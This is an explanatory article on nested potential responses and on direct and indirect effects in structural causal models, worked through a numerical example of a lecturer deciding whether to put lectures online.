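# Nested potential responses in structural causal models: how a decision affects utility through an intermediate variable

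## A decision, an intermediate variable and a utility in one causal model

In the mathematical theory of causation, a nested potential response is the value an outcome would take if a decision had affected it only through one intermediate variable. Statisticians use such quantities to separate a treatment's direct effect from its indirect effects, and AI researchers use them to work out which parts of the environment an agent has reason to influence. Both groups start from a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that give each variable's value from its direct causes and a background factor, with probabilities for the background factors. Judea Pearl's *Causality* (2009) sets out the standard theory of these models.

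A small example from Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, has all the necessary parts. A lecturer must decide whether to put lectures online. Doing so may help students directly, because they can go over the material again before the test. It may also keep some of them away from the lecture hall, which hurts their results. Write D for the decision, with D = 1 if the lectures go online and D = 0 if they do not. The intermediate variable X is attendance: X = 1 if a given student attends and X = 0 otherwise. U is the utility, the quantity the lecturer wants to be high, and here it is the student's test score. With illustrative numbers, the score follows the equation

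U = 40 + 30X + 20D − 10DX.

A student who does not attend and has no online lectures scores 40. Attending adds 30 points if there are no online lectures. Online lectures add 20 points for an absent student but only 10 for one who attends, because the two ways of learning the material overlap. The last term of the equation accounts for this overlap.

### Equations and background factors

The model also needs an equation for attendance, and students differ in how they react to online lectures. Suppose that 30% of them attend whatever the lecturer does, 50% attend only if the lectures are not online, and 20% never attend. The background factor ε_X records which kind of student is in question, and the equation for X then has three cases:

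- X = 1 for a student who always attends
- X = 1 − D for a student who attends only if the lectures are not online
- X = 0 for a student who never attends

The score has a background factor of its own, ε_U, which in this example has no influence.

Background factors stand for whatever the model leaves out, according to *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by largely the same group. For attendance, that might be a long commute, a morning job or a dislike of crowded rooms. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013, originally from 1994) explains why a factor with three values can represent so many circumstances. However many there are, together they fix how a student would respond to each of the two decisions. A yes-or-no variable can respond to another in only four ways: it can always be 1, always be 0, copy the other variable or do the opposite.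 All circumstances that lead to the same response can therefore go into one class. The lecture example uses three of the four classes and gives probability zero to the fourth, which would hold students who attend only if the lectures are online.

Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, arrive at the same classes from decision theory. They begin with what the statistician Leonard Savage called a state of the world, a description complete enough to determine, together with the act a person chooses, what happens. In one of their examples, a doctor recommends for or against a drug. Some patients comply with the recommendation, some defy it, some take the drug whatever the doctor advises and some never take it. If "not online" is treated as the recommendation, the lecturer's students include compliers, always-takers and never-takers but no defiers.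 Usually nobody can observe the state of the world. For example, a smoker who quits will not find out for certain what continuing to smoke would have done.

In general, a structural causal model has four components: the variables it explains, a background factor for each variable, a function for each variable that gives its value from its direct causes and its background factor, and a probability distribution P over the background factors. No variable may cause itself through any chain of functions. Once the background factors have definite values, written ε, the functions determine every other variable in turn, from causes to effects. W(ε) is the value of a variable W computed this way. The probability that W equals w is the sum of P(ε) over all ε for which W(ε) = w. For instance, two kinds of student attend when the lectures are not online, so the probability of attendance is 0.3 + 0.5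 = 0.8.

Carey et al. and Everitt et al. also assume that the background factors are independent of one another. In the example, a student's type then carries no information about the other influences on the score. The assumption would fail if diligent students both attended every lecture and did better in tests for reasons outside the model. Heckerman and Shachter do not require this independence. In a variant of their drug example, a gene affects how patients react both to the doctor's recommendation and to the drug.

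### Interventions and potential responses

An intervention, which Pearl writes as do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves all the other equations unchanged. For example, setting attendance to 0 replaces the three-case equation above with X = 0 and keeps the equation for the score.

Setting X to 0 differs from observing that X is 0. Suppose the lecturer chooses D by tossing a fair coin. If we see that a student is absent, we can infer that the lectures are probably online, because 70% of students stay away when lectures are online and only 20% when they are not. The probability that D = 1 rises from 50% to about 78%, and the absent student's expected score is about 56. Suppose instead that a transport strike keeps home a student who might otherwise have come. The strike is unrelated to the coin toss, so the probability that the lectures are online stays at 50% and the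 expected score is 50.

Whether a real action counts as an intervention in this sense is itself a causal question, and Heckerman and Shachter criticize Pearl for treating the notion as basic. They imagine giving a person a large sum of money that the person knows is stolen. The gift makes the person wealthy, but for most people it also affects happiness directly, so it does not count as an intervention on wealth. They require that an intervention affect other variables only through the variable it sets. By that standard, the strike qualifies only if it affects the student's score solely through the variable it sets, which rules out a strike that also made the student late for the test.

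The potential response X_d is the value X would take if someone set the decision to d, for given background factors. It is the value of X in the model after the equation for D is replaced with D = d. The score also has potential responses. U_0 is what a student would score without online lectures, and U_1 is what the same student would score with them, with attendance adjusting as it naturally would in each case. The equations give these values for each kind of student.

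| Kind of student | Share | X_0 | X_1 | U_0 | U_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always attends | 30% | 1 | 1 | 70 | 80 |
| Attends only if lectures are not online | 50% | 1 | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| Never attends | 20% | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Average over all students | | 0.8 | 0.3 | 64 | 66 |

Each row shows one kind of student under both decisions. Going online makes half of the students lose 10 points each, while the always-attenders gain 10 and the never-attenders gain 20.

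### Policies and optimal decisions

Until now D has had no equation of its own, apart from the coin, because the lecturer is free to choose. Carey and colleagues define a structural causal influence model as a structural causal model that contains a decision without an equation and one or more utility variables. Utility variables are real-valued and do not cause anything else in the model. If there are several, the agent cares about their sum.

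A policy is a rule that determines the decision D from what the agent observes. Like any other variable, D has a background factor ε_D, which a policy can use to randomize the decision. The policy supplies the missing equation for D, which turns the influence model into an ordinary structural causal model. Everything in the previous subsection then applies, including interventions on D, which override the policy.

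The decision context is the set of variables the agent observes before choosing. In the model's graph, these variables have an arrow into D. The simple lecture example has an empty context, since the lecturer learns nothing beforehand. In a larger version, Carey and colleagues let the lecturer know how many graduate students are in the class and how reviewers received the lecturer's latest paper. Which students will fall ill also affects attendance, but the lecturer cannot know this in time, so it is not part of the context.

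The expected utility of a policy is the average of U over the background factors when the decision follows that policy. An optimal policy is one whose expected utility no other policy exceeds. For the two simplest policies in the lecture example the calculation is short:

- D = 0: 80% of students attend and score 70, the rest score 40, so expected utility is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64.
- D = 1: 30% of students attend and score 80, the rest score 60, so expected utility is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 60 = 66.

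A policy that goes online with probability p has expected utility 64 + 2p, which is highest at p = 1. Always going online is therefore the only optimal policy, though it beats never going online by just two points.

The best decision would change if the lecturer knew every student's type and could grant online access one student at a time. The lecturer would then withhold access from students who would stop attending if they had it. Those students would score 70, the always-attenders 80 and the never-attenders 60, for an average of 71. Decision analysts call this five-point improvement the value of information. It is the most points the lecturer should give up for any test or survey that might reveal the types.

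In 1990, the decision analyst Ronald Howard proposed a type of diagram for calculations of this sort, now called Howard canonical form. In this form, anything that responds to a decision is a fixed function of that decision and of factors the decision cannot affect. Heckerman and Shachter generalised it to let the functions take other variables as inputs as well as decisions. Everitt and colleagues credit the structural causal influence model to the statistician Philip Dawid, who in 2002 called it a functional influence diagram. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends the framework with constraints on what an agent may decide and inputs that have no probabilities attached, so that modellers can join small models into larger ones.

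### Why probabilities alone are not enough

The lecturer could have chosen between D = 0 and D = 1 using only the attendance rates under each decision, 80% and 30%, without knowing about types of student. Heckerman and Shachter agree that an ordinary influence diagram, which holds probabilities and no background factors, is adequate for making decisions under uncertainty. Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, goes further and argues that the equations add nothing when we predict the effects of interventions. Given any set of probabilities for an effect at each value of its cause, one can invent many different pairs of background factor and function that reproduce them.

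The equations matter when a question concerns the same case under two decisions. Pearl distinguishes three layers of causal question, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels seeing, doing and imagining. The first two cover the absent student and the transport strike. A third-layer question is what share of the students who stay away when the lectures are online would have attended if the lectures had not been online. In the example, 70% of all students stay away when the lectures are online, and 50% of all students stay away but would otherwise have attended, so the answer is five in seven, or about 71%.

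In a different population, 10% of students always attend, 70% attend only if the lectures are not online, 20% attend only if they are online, and none stay away in both cases. Attendance is again 80% without online lectures and 30% with them, and expected utility is again 64 and 66. But every student who stays away when the lectures are online would have attended if they were not, so the answer to the same question is now 100%. Other mixtures of the four types with the same attendance rates can give any answer between 71% and 100%.

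Balke and Pearl illustrate this with two party guests. Bob goes to 90% of the parties that Ann attends and misses 90% of those she misses. Tonight both are absent, and we want to know whether Bob would have come if Ann had. Two explanations of his behavior fit the same observed frequencies but give different answers. If he occasionally misses Ann's parties because of illness or a deadline, the probability that he would have come is about 90%. If he misses them only when he is angry with Ann, and then does the opposite of whatever she does, his absence tonight alongside hers shows that he is not angry, so he would certainly have come.

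Records of Bob's past attendance cannot settle which story is true, and Dawid holds that no data on the variables themselves, with or without interventions, can settle such matters in general. Observational data alone settle even less. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) recounts that Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, in almost all structural causal models, observational data leave questions in both higher layers unsettled. Writing equations with a shared background factor therefore adds an assumption about how individual cases behave. The assumption gives such questions a definite answer within the model, because the student's type stays the same while the decision changes.

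A nested potential response needs this kind of model because it is the score a student would get if the lectures stayed offline but the student's attendance were what it would have been with the lectures online.

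## What a nested potential response is and how to compute it

For a student who attends only if the lectures are not online, the nested potential response just described is 40, because the student misses the lectures and has no recordings.

For any background factors ε and any decision d, the definition is

U_{X_d}(ε) = U_x(ε), where x = X_d(ε).

The right-hand side is an ordinary potential response in which X is set to x and the policy still determines the decision. The only new part is that x is the value X would take under decision d, for the same ε. Everitt and colleagues define nested potential responses this way. Carey and colleagues define them for any three variables, so the first variable need not be a decision and the outcome need not be a utility.

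### The computation, step by step

To compute a nested potential response from a fully specified model:

1. Fix the background factors ε. In the lecture example, this means choosing one kind of student.
2. Set the decision to d and compute X. The result is X_d(ε).
3. Restore the actual decision by putting the policy back in place as the equation for D.
4. Set X to the value from step 2 and compute U.
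5. Repeat for every ε and average the results, weighting each by its probability P(ε).

Steps 2 and 4 use different versions of the model, and the value of X is the only result carried from step 2 to step 4. Both versions use the same background factors, so they describe the same student. Statisticians call the nested potential response a cross-world quantity because it combines values for one case under two incompatible decisions.

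Under the optimal policy, the lecturer puts the lectures online, so D = 1. If d = 0, U_{X_0} is the score a student would get with online lectures but with the attendance they would have had without them.

- A student who always attends has X_0 = 1. The score is 40 + 30 + 20 − 10 = 80, which is also the student's actual score.
- A student who attends only if the lectures are not online also has X_0 = 1 and so also gets 80. This student's actual score is 60, because with the lectures online the student stays away.
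- A student who never attends has X_0 = 0 and gets 40 + 20 = 60, again the same as the actual score.

The average is 0.3 × 80 + 0.5 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 76, ten points above the actual average of 66. The second group accounts for the whole difference, since it makes up half of the class and each student in it gains 20 points.

A lecturer could approximate this situation by secretly recording the lectures and releasing the recordings after the last lecture. Students would attend as if nothing were going online but would still have the recordings when they prepared for the test. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013, originally from 2001) gives an opposite example from business, in which a firm wants to know what it would gain by bluffing a competitor into believing that the firm has made a certain decision. The competitor's reaction is then X_d, while the firm's real decision doesn't change.

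### Similar expressions with different meanings

Three other expressions look similar to U_{X_d}. The first, U_d, is the utility when everything downstream of the decision responds to d. For d = 0 it averages 64, because students lose the recordings and also return to their old attendance, whereas in U_{X_0} only their attendance returns to its old level.

U_x, by contrast, gives X the same value in every case. If all students attended and the lectures were online, each would score 80, including those who would not attend under either of the lecturer's decisions. Under U_{X_0}, these students stay at home. They make up 20% of the class and each scores 20 points less than if they attended, so the average of U_{X_0} is 76 rather than 80.

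The third expression, U_{d,X_{d'}}, is the utility when the decision is fixed at d and X has the value it would take under d'. Since d and d' may be the same or different, the lecture example has four combinations.

| Kind of student | Share | U_{0,X_0} | U_{0,X_1} | U_{1,X_0} | U_{1,X_1} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always attends | 30% | 70 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Attends only if lectures are not online | 50% | 70 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
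| Never attends | 20% | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Average over all students | | 64 | 49 | 76 | 66 |

U_{X_d} needs only one index because the other is the actual decision. In full, U_{X_d}(ε) = U_{D(ε),X_d(ε)}(ε). Under the policy of always going online, U_{X_0} is therefore the same as U_{1,X_0}. The two differ when the policy does not always choose the same decision. If the lecturer decides by tossing a fair coin, U_{X_0} averages 76 in the half of cases where the lectures go online and 64 in the half where they stay offline. The overall average is 70, which is not in the bottom row of the table.

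We can also set the decision to d and leave X at its "natural" value, the one it would have without any intervention. We write the result as U_{d,X}. *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (2014) covers interventions of this type. If the lecturer normally keeps lectures offline, U_{1,X} is the score with online lectures and normal attendance, which is again U_{1,X_0}.

### Origin of the idea and its names

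The two-index form is older and goes back to Robins and Greenland's *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992). They wanted to separate the direct effect of an exposure from its effects through an intermediate variable. Epidemiologists usually did this by adjusting statistically for the intermediate variable, which Robins and Greenland showed can give biased results.

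Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, explain the 1992 definition with a trial in which some smokers quit and others continue. Let D = 1 if a person continues to smoke and D = 0 if the person quits. Let X indicate whether the person has high blood pressure a month later, and let the outcome U indicate whether the person has had a heart attack by the end of three months. Then U_{1,X_0} indicates whether a continuing smoker would have a heart attack if smoking had not changed the smoker's blood pressure. Robins and Greenland called the difference U_{1,X_0} − U_0 the pure direct effect. Pearl adopted the definition in 2001 and renamed the difference the natural direct effect.

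Pearl called these expressions nested counterfactuals, and the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls them nested potential outcomes. Carey and colleagues used the name "nested potential response" in their 2020 paper, which introduced the concept to the study of agents' incentives. Everitt and colleagues use both that name and "nested counterfactual". The expression in the incentives papers has a single index because the agent's policy determines the decision, whereas statisticians set it by intervention.

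### When the nested quantity equals the actual utility

If the agent's policy gives D = d for a given ε, then U_{X_d}(ε) = U(ε). Setting D to d replaces the policy with a constant equal to the decision the agent already takes, so every variable downstream of D keeps its value, including X, which gives X_d(ε) = X(ε). Setting X to X(ε) then changes nothing, so U also keeps its value.

Pearl calls the two-index version of this rule, U_d = U_{d,X_d}, the law of composition. It explains why the first and last columns of the table repeat the values of U_0 and U_1 from the previous section. Robins and Richardson build the rule into their models by computing X_d and then evaluating U at d and that value of X to obtain U_d.

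In a structural causal model, the rule follows from the equations. For real people, it rests on an assumption that statisticians call consistency. *Equivalence between direct and indirect effects with different sets of intermediate variables* (2016) states that if a variable has the value x, the outcome we observe is the one we would have seen had someone set the variable to x. Robins and Richardson add that it must not matter whether a person chose the treatment freely or was forced to take it. In the lecture example, consistency would fail if students the lecturer forced to attend learned less than students who chose to attend.

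There are also two situations in which U_{X_d} = U for every decision d, whether or not the agent takes it.

**D does not affect X.** Suppose no chain of arrows leads from D to X. An intervention on D changes only the equation for D, and the calculation of X uses neither D nor anything D influences, so X_d(ε) = X(ε) for every ε. Setting X to the value it already has leaves the utility unchanged, so U_{X_d}(ε) = U(ε). In Carey and colleagues' larger version of the lecture example, this holds if X is the number of graduate students in the class or a student's illness, since putting lectures online changes neither.

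**X does not affect U.** If no chain of arrows leads from X to U, then U_x(ε) = U(ε) for every value x, including X_d(ε), so again U_{X_d}(ε) = U(ε). For instance, if X were the number of empty seats in the lecture hall, going online would change X, but the test scores would not depend on X.

Everitt and colleagues prove both cases for each ε separately. The equality therefore holds for individual students as well as for averages, and under any policy.

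U_{X_d} can equal U in every case even if D affects X and X affects U. Suppose that students attend none, half or all of the lectures, and that going online makes some drop from all to half but has no other effect on attendance. Suppose also that the score depends on whether a student attends any lectures, but not on how many. Then the decision affects attendance and attendance affects the score, but dropping from all lectures to half doesn't change anyone's score.

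### Why no fixed value of X is enough

Six interventions are possible in the lecture example. The lecturer can put the lectures online or not, and in either case can leave attendance alone, make everyone attend or keep everyone away. The average scores are as follows.

| | Attendance left alone | Everyone attends | Nobody attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lectures not online | 64 | 70 | 40 |
| Lectures online | 66 | 80 | 60 |

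None of the six gives 76, because a fixed value of X is the same for every student, whereas X_0 is 1 for some students and 0 for others. A fixed value would be enough only if X_d were the same for every student. For example, if all students came whenever the lectures were offline, U_{X_0} would be the score with X = 1.

*Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (Correa, Lee and Bareinboim, 2021) therefore defines intervention more broadly, as replacing a variable's equation with another function of the background factors. It calls an intervention natural if the new function is itself a potential response. To obtain U_{X_0} in the lecture example, we replace X = 1 − D with X = 1 for the students who attend only if the lectures are not online, and leave the rest of the attendance equation unchanged. Attendance then no longer depends on the decision, but it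 still differs between students. With D = 1, the changed model gives scores of 80, 80 and 60, as before.

Pearl makes a similar point about a drug that causes headaches. The manufacturer wants to remove this side effect and asks how well the drug would then work. The calculation must give each patient the headache, or lack of one, that the patient would have had without the drug. Setting "headache" to zero for all patients would be wrong, because some would have a headache for other reasons. Pearl argues that such questions are about which causal paths are active, and that they can't be expressed by fixing the values of variables in the model.

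A natural intervention is harder to carry out on real people than in a model. As *A First Course in Causal Inference* explains, a researcher who treats someone would also have to know what value the intermediate variable would have taken for that person without the treatment, which would require another experiment "in the parallel world". The textbook mentions using an untreated person as a stand-in, but only under strong assumptions about how alike people are. Some causal models describe only the probabilities that result from interventions and do not assume that individual cases have potential responses. Robins and Richardson note that nested potential responses are undefined in these models.

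### Unnesting

Correa and colleagues prove that one can always rewrite the probability of a nested expression using expressions without nesting. For a single intermediate variable with finitely many values, their counterfactual unnesting theorem states that

P(U_{X_d} = u) = Σ_x P(U_x = u and X_d = x).

The proof groups the values ε of the background factors by the value of X_d(ε). In the group where X_d(ε) = x, U_{X_d}(ε) equals U_x(ε) by definition, so the nested response equals u exactly when U_x(ε) = u. Each ε belongs to only one group, so adding the probabilities of these cases across the groups gives the probability on the left.

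Each term on the right is a joint probability of events under two different interventions, one on X and one on D. In a structural causal model, this is the total probability of the values of ε for which every response, computed in its own modified version of the model, has the required value (Xia, Pan and Bareinboim, 2022, *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation*).

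In the lecture example with D = 1 and d = 0, the possible scores are 80 and 60. With the lectures online, U_x is 80 for everyone if x = 1 and 60 for everyone if x = 0. The theorem gives:

- P(U_{X_0} = 80) = P(U_{X=1} = 80 and X_0 = 1) + P(U_{X=0} = 80 and X_0 = 0) = 0.8 + 0 = 0.8
- P(U_{X_0} = 60) = P(U_{X=1} = 60 and X_0 = 1) + P(U_{X=0} = 60 and X_0 = 0) = 0 + 0.2 = 0.2

The expected score is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 76, in agreement with the calculation by type.

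Here we could have found the two probabilities in each term separately and multiplied them, because every student has the same U_{X=1} and the same U_{X=0}. That shortcut can fail when students differ in how much they learn from a lecture. Suppose that, with the lectures online, the students who never attend would score 100 if they did. U_{X_0} still averages 76, because these students stay at home (X_0 = 0). But the average of U_{X=1} rises from 80 to 84, so the shortcut gives 0.8 × 84 + 0.2 × 60 = 79.2. This is the average score if the lecturer sent a randomly chosen 80% of the class to the lectures. It is higher than 76 because the random 80% would include some of the students who would score 100.

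In this variant, a student's type affects both attendance and what the student gains from it, so the background factors of X and U are no longer independent. Carey and colleagues' assumptions exclude this case, while Correa and colleagues and Xia and colleagues allow variables to share background factors. The theorem still holds with shared factors, but knowing each response's distribution separately is not enough to compute the sum.

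### More than one level of nesting

Expressions can also contain several levels. Suppose that half of the 30 points a student gains from attending come from being in the room and the other half from the notes the student takes there. Let W = 1 if a student has notes and W = 0 otherwise. Only students who attend take notes, so W = X, and the score equation becomes

U = 40 + 15X + 15W + 20D − 10DX.

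All scores under the lecturer's two decisions stay as they were. We can now consider U_{W_{X_0}}, the score a student would get with their actual attendance but the notes they would have had without online lectures. To compute it, we start with the innermost expression, X_0, which is the student's attendance without online lectures. W_{X_0} is the notes that result from that attendance, and U_{W_{X_0}} is the score with those notes when D and X keep their actual values.

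If the lectures were online, a student who attends only when lectures are not online would be absent but have a full set of notes. This student's score would be 40 + 15 + 20 = 75, which is between the actual score of 60 and the U_{X_0} score of 80. Students of the other two kinds have the same notes either way, so their scores stay at 80 and 60. The average score is 0.3 × 80 + 0.5 × 75 + 0.2 × 60 = 73.5.

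For the student who scores 75, the calculation sets attendance to 1 in the equation for notes and to 0 in the equation for the score. *A General Method for Deriving Tight Symbolic Bounds on Causal Effects* (2020) deals with queries in which a variable takes different values in different equations. Its method labels each value with the path along which it applies, because the variable's name alone would be ambiguous.

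The unnesting theorem removes one level at a time. The first application splits the probability according to the value w of W_{X_d}, and the second splits each part according to the value x of X_d:

P(U_{W_{X_d}} = u) = Σ_w Σ_x P(U_w = u and W_x = w and X_d = x).

For a score of 75 with D = 1 and d = 0, only the term with w = 1 and x = 1 is above zero. Its value is 0.5, and it covers the students who are absent when lectures are online but would otherwise attend.

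## Direct, indirect and total effects of a decision

In the lecture example, students average 64 if the lectures stay offline and 66 if they go online. They would average 76 if the lectures went online but attendance stayed as it was, and 49 if the lectures stayed offline but attendance fell as if they had gone online. From these four averages we can work out how much of the effect of going online passes through attendance. Pearl defines four effects of a move from an old decision d to a new decision d':

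- The total effect, E[U_{d'}] − E[U_d], is the expected change in utility when everything downstream of the decision responds.
- The controlled direct effect, E[U_{d',x}] − E[U_{d,x}], is the expected change when X has one chosen value x for everyone.
- The natural direct effect, E[U_{d',X_d}] − E[U_d], is the expected change when X keeps, case by case, the value it had under the old decision.
- The natural indirect effect, E[U_{d,X_{d'}}] − E[U_d], is the expected change when the decision stays the same and X takes, case by case, the value it would have under the new decision.

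For the move from D = 0 to D = 1, the values are as follows.

| Effect of going online | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 66 − 64 | +2 |
| Controlled direct, nobody attends (X = 0) | 60 − 40 | +20 |
| Controlled direct, everyone attends (X = 1) | 80 − 70 | +10 |
| Natural direct | 76 − 64 | +12 |
| Natural indirect | 49 − 64 | −15 |

The natural direct effect is a weighted average of the two controlled effects, so it lies between them. The weights always come from the distribution of X under the old decision. Without online lectures, 80% of students attend and 20% do not, so the natural direct effect is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12. Pearl derives this formula for simple models in which, as here, the background factors are independent.

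### Fixed values and natural values

Pearl calls the controlled effect prescriptive and the natural effects descriptive. He illustrates the difference with a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug. For this patient, the drug works only in combination with aspirin. With D for the drug, X for aspirin and U for recovery, the equations are X = D and U = DX.

Without the drug, the patient takes no aspirin, so X_0 = 0. If we give the patient the drug but keep X at 0, the patient does not recover, so the natural direct effect is zero. If we instead prescribe aspirin whether or not the patient gets the drug, the patient recovers only with the drug, so the controlled direct effect at X = 1 is one.

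Both answers are correct but serve different purposes. A doctor deciding whether to encourage aspirin during the treatment needs the controlled effects, with and without aspirin. A researcher who has seen treated patients recover more often and wonders whether the drug itself or their extra aspirin is responsible needs the natural direct effect. So does the manufacturer from the previous section who wants to remove the drug's side effect. The total effect is enough for someone who only wants to know how much good the drug does given people's present aspirin habits.

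Putting the lectures online would add 10 points if the university made attendance compulsory, and 20 if it closed the lecture hall. If the lecturer recorded the lectures in secret and released them after the last one, the recordings would add 12.

Unlike the controlled effect, the natural direct effect depends on how much aspirin each patient would have taken without the drug, so measuring it is as hard as carrying out a natural intervention.

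### Why an indirect effect has no controlled version

Holding X fixed blocks the path through X and leaves the direct path open. To isolate the indirect effect, we would have to block only the direct path, but that path is a single arrow from D to U, with no variable on it to hold fixed. Holding D fixed would block both paths. Because of this difficulty, Pearl wrote in 2000 that indirect effects had no operational meaning, a view he gave up the following year.

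The natural indirect effect avoids the problem by keeping D at its old value and setting X to the value it would have had under the new decision. Since D does not change, the direct path contributes nothing to the effect. In the lecture example, students stay away as they would if lectures were recorded, but they have no recordings.

Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect does not give a controlled indirect effect, because the remainder can differ from zero even when there is no indirect path. In the example, the remainder is 2 − 20 = −18 with attendance fixed at 0 and 2 − 10 = −8 with attendance fixed at 1. Now suppose that going online had no influence on attendance and 80% of students came either way. The total effect would be 12, and subtracting the controlled direct effect of 20 at X = 0 would leave −8, although no student's attendance would have changed.

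The subtraction is still useful for measuring how much of the total effect would disappear if someone fixed X. Robins and Greenland consider a quantity of this kind, the share of exposure-caused disease that doctors could prevent by controlling the intermediate variable. They point out that researchers can estimate this share in some studies where they cannot separate the direct and indirect effects.

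### Why 12 and −15 do not add up to 2

The natural direct and indirect effects of going online add up to −3, five points below the total effect. The effects for each kind of student explain this difference.

| Kind of student | Share | Total | Natural direct | Natural indirect | Total minus the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always attends | 30% | +10 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Attends only if lectures are not online | 50% | −10 | +10 | −30 | +10 |
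| Never attends | 20% | +20 | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all students | | +2 | +12 | −15 | +5 |

The total effect differs from the sum of the natural direct and indirect effects only for students whose attendance changes. Their natural direct effect is the 10 points they would gain from recordings if they still attended. Their natural indirect effect is the 30 points they would lose if they stayed away without recordings. When the lectures go online, these students are absent and have recordings, which add 20 points for an absent student. Neither natural effect includes the extra 10 points.

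Statisticians call this interaction: the effect of D on U depends on the value of X. In the score equation, the term −10DX is responsible for it. For any decision and intermediate variable that take the values 0 and 1, we can write the discrepancy as a formula. Let U_{d,x} be the score under decision d with attendance x. Because X_{d'} is 0 or 1,

U_{d,X_{d'}} = U_{d,0} + (U_{d,1} − U_{d,0}) X_{d'}.

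Putting this into the definitions of the three effects gives, for each case,

total − natural direct − natural indirect = (U_{1,1} − U_{1,0} − U_{0,1} + U_{0,0}) (X_1 − X_0).

The first bracket is the interaction, which is 80 − 60 − 70 + 40 = −10 for every student. The second bracket is the change in attendance, which averages 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. Their product is the missing +5. The discrepancy would be zero if going online did not change anyone's attendance, or if recordings were worth the same to everyone.

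Interaction can account for an entire effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* recounts an example from Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then combines with them to attack the disease. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work against the disease alone. The natural direct and indirect effects are therefore both zero, yet the drug cures the patient. The aspirin patient's equations have the same form, so for that patient too the total effect is one and both natural effects are zero.

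The sum of the direct and indirect effects can also exceed the total effect. Suppose a lecturer emails the class about a change of room, and a class representative forwards every such email. Either message is enough to inform a student. The email has a natural direct effect of one and a natural indirect effect of one, but its total effect is also one, because the second message adds nothing once a student is informed. Naftali Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects* (2019), describes adding the effects in such cases as double counting.

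### Two exact identities and the choice of baseline

Pearl replaces the faulty sum with two equations that hold in every model. Each uses one effect of the move from d to d' and one effect of the reverse move:

total effect (d → d') = natural direct effect (d → d') − natural indirect effect (d' → d)

total effect (d → d') = natural indirect effect (d → d') − natural direct effect (d' → d)

For the reverse move, the lecturer starts with the lectures online and an average score of 66. Restoring the old attendance while keeping the recordings would raise the average to 76, so the reverse indirect effect is +10. Removing the recordings while keeping the new, lower attendance would reduce the average to 49, so the reverse direct effect is −17. The identities then give the total effect of putting the lectures online as 12 − 10 = 2 and as −15 − (−17) = 2.

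The first identity holds because the natural direct effect is E[U_{d',X_d}] − E[U_d] and the reverse indirect effect is E[U_{d',X_d}] − E[U_{d'}]. Subtracting the second effect from the first cancels the nested term and leaves E[U_{d'}] − E[U_d]. The second identity follows in the same way, with E[U_{d,X_{d'}}] cancelling.

The reverse indirect effect also links these definitions to the single-index expression U_{X_d}. If an agent always takes the same decision, E[U_{X_d}] − E[U] is the natural indirect effect of moving from that decision to d.

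Robins and Greenland already had both splits of the total effect in 1992. They distinguished "pure" effects, which leave the interaction out, from "total" direct and indirect effects, which include it. The numbers for going online are:

| | Pure | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | E[U_{1,X_0}] − E[U_0] = +12 | E[U_1] − E[U_{0,X_1}] = +17 |
| Indirect | E[U_{0,X_1}] − E[U_0] = −15 | E[U_1] − E[U_{1,X_0}] = −10 |

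The total effect of +2 is the pure effect along one path plus the total effect along the other, either 12 − 10 or −15 + 17. Adding the two pure effects leaves out the five points of interaction, and adding the two total effects counts them twice.

The names can cause confusion. *Causal mediation analysis*, an overview for health researchers, divides the total effect into a natural direct and a natural indirect effect. With interaction, these add up to the total only if "natural indirect effect" means −10 rather than Pearl's −15. The overview also mentions a finer division into four parts. In this example, recordings add 20 points when nobody attends. Their interaction with the attendance there would have been without recordings subtracts 8 (−10 × 0.8), and their interaction with the change in attendance adds 5. The change in attendance by itself subtracts 15. The sum is 20 − 8 + 5 − 15 =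 2.

Percentages are of little use when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. For example, the total indirect effect of −10 is −500% of the overall effect, which cannot be interpreted as a share.

Weinberger calls the pure effects "sufficient" and the total ones "necessary", and explains that they are relevant to people in different situations. For a lecturer who has not put the lectures online, recordings would add 12 if attendance stayed as it is. For a lecturer who has already put them online, the recordings now contribute 17, given how many students are at home. They contribute more in the second case because more students depend on them.

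Weinberger takes this as a reason to stop thinking of the total effect as a sum of contributions from separate paths, because when the paths interact, the contribution of one depends on the other. He prefers to say that a natural effect describes how much of a particular change would reach the outcome if only one path transmitted it. This interpretation is sound with or without interaction. It also makes the dependence on a starting point easier to accept, because any change is defined relative to a starting point.

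### When the effects do add up

In linear models, the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect. Suppose that

X = g + fD + ε_X

U = a + bX + cD + ε_U,

where a, b, c, f and g are constants. If we set the decision to d in the equation for U and to d' in the equation for X, we get

U_{d,X_{d'}} = a + b(g + fd' + ε_X) + cd + ε_U.

A move from d to d' then has a natural direct effect of c(d' − d) and a natural indirect effect of bf(d' − d). The total effect is their sum, (c + bf)(d' − d). Pearl explains this using the identities. In a linear model, every effect is proportional to the size of the change, so reversing the move only reverses the effect's sign. Subtracting the reverse effect is therefore the same as adding the forward one.

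The controlled direct effect in this model is also c(d' − d), whatever value X has, so a researcher who works only with linear models never has to choose between a controlled and a natural direct effect. If the decision and X interact, there is a controlled direct effect for each value of X, according to Columbia Public Health's *Causal Mediation*.

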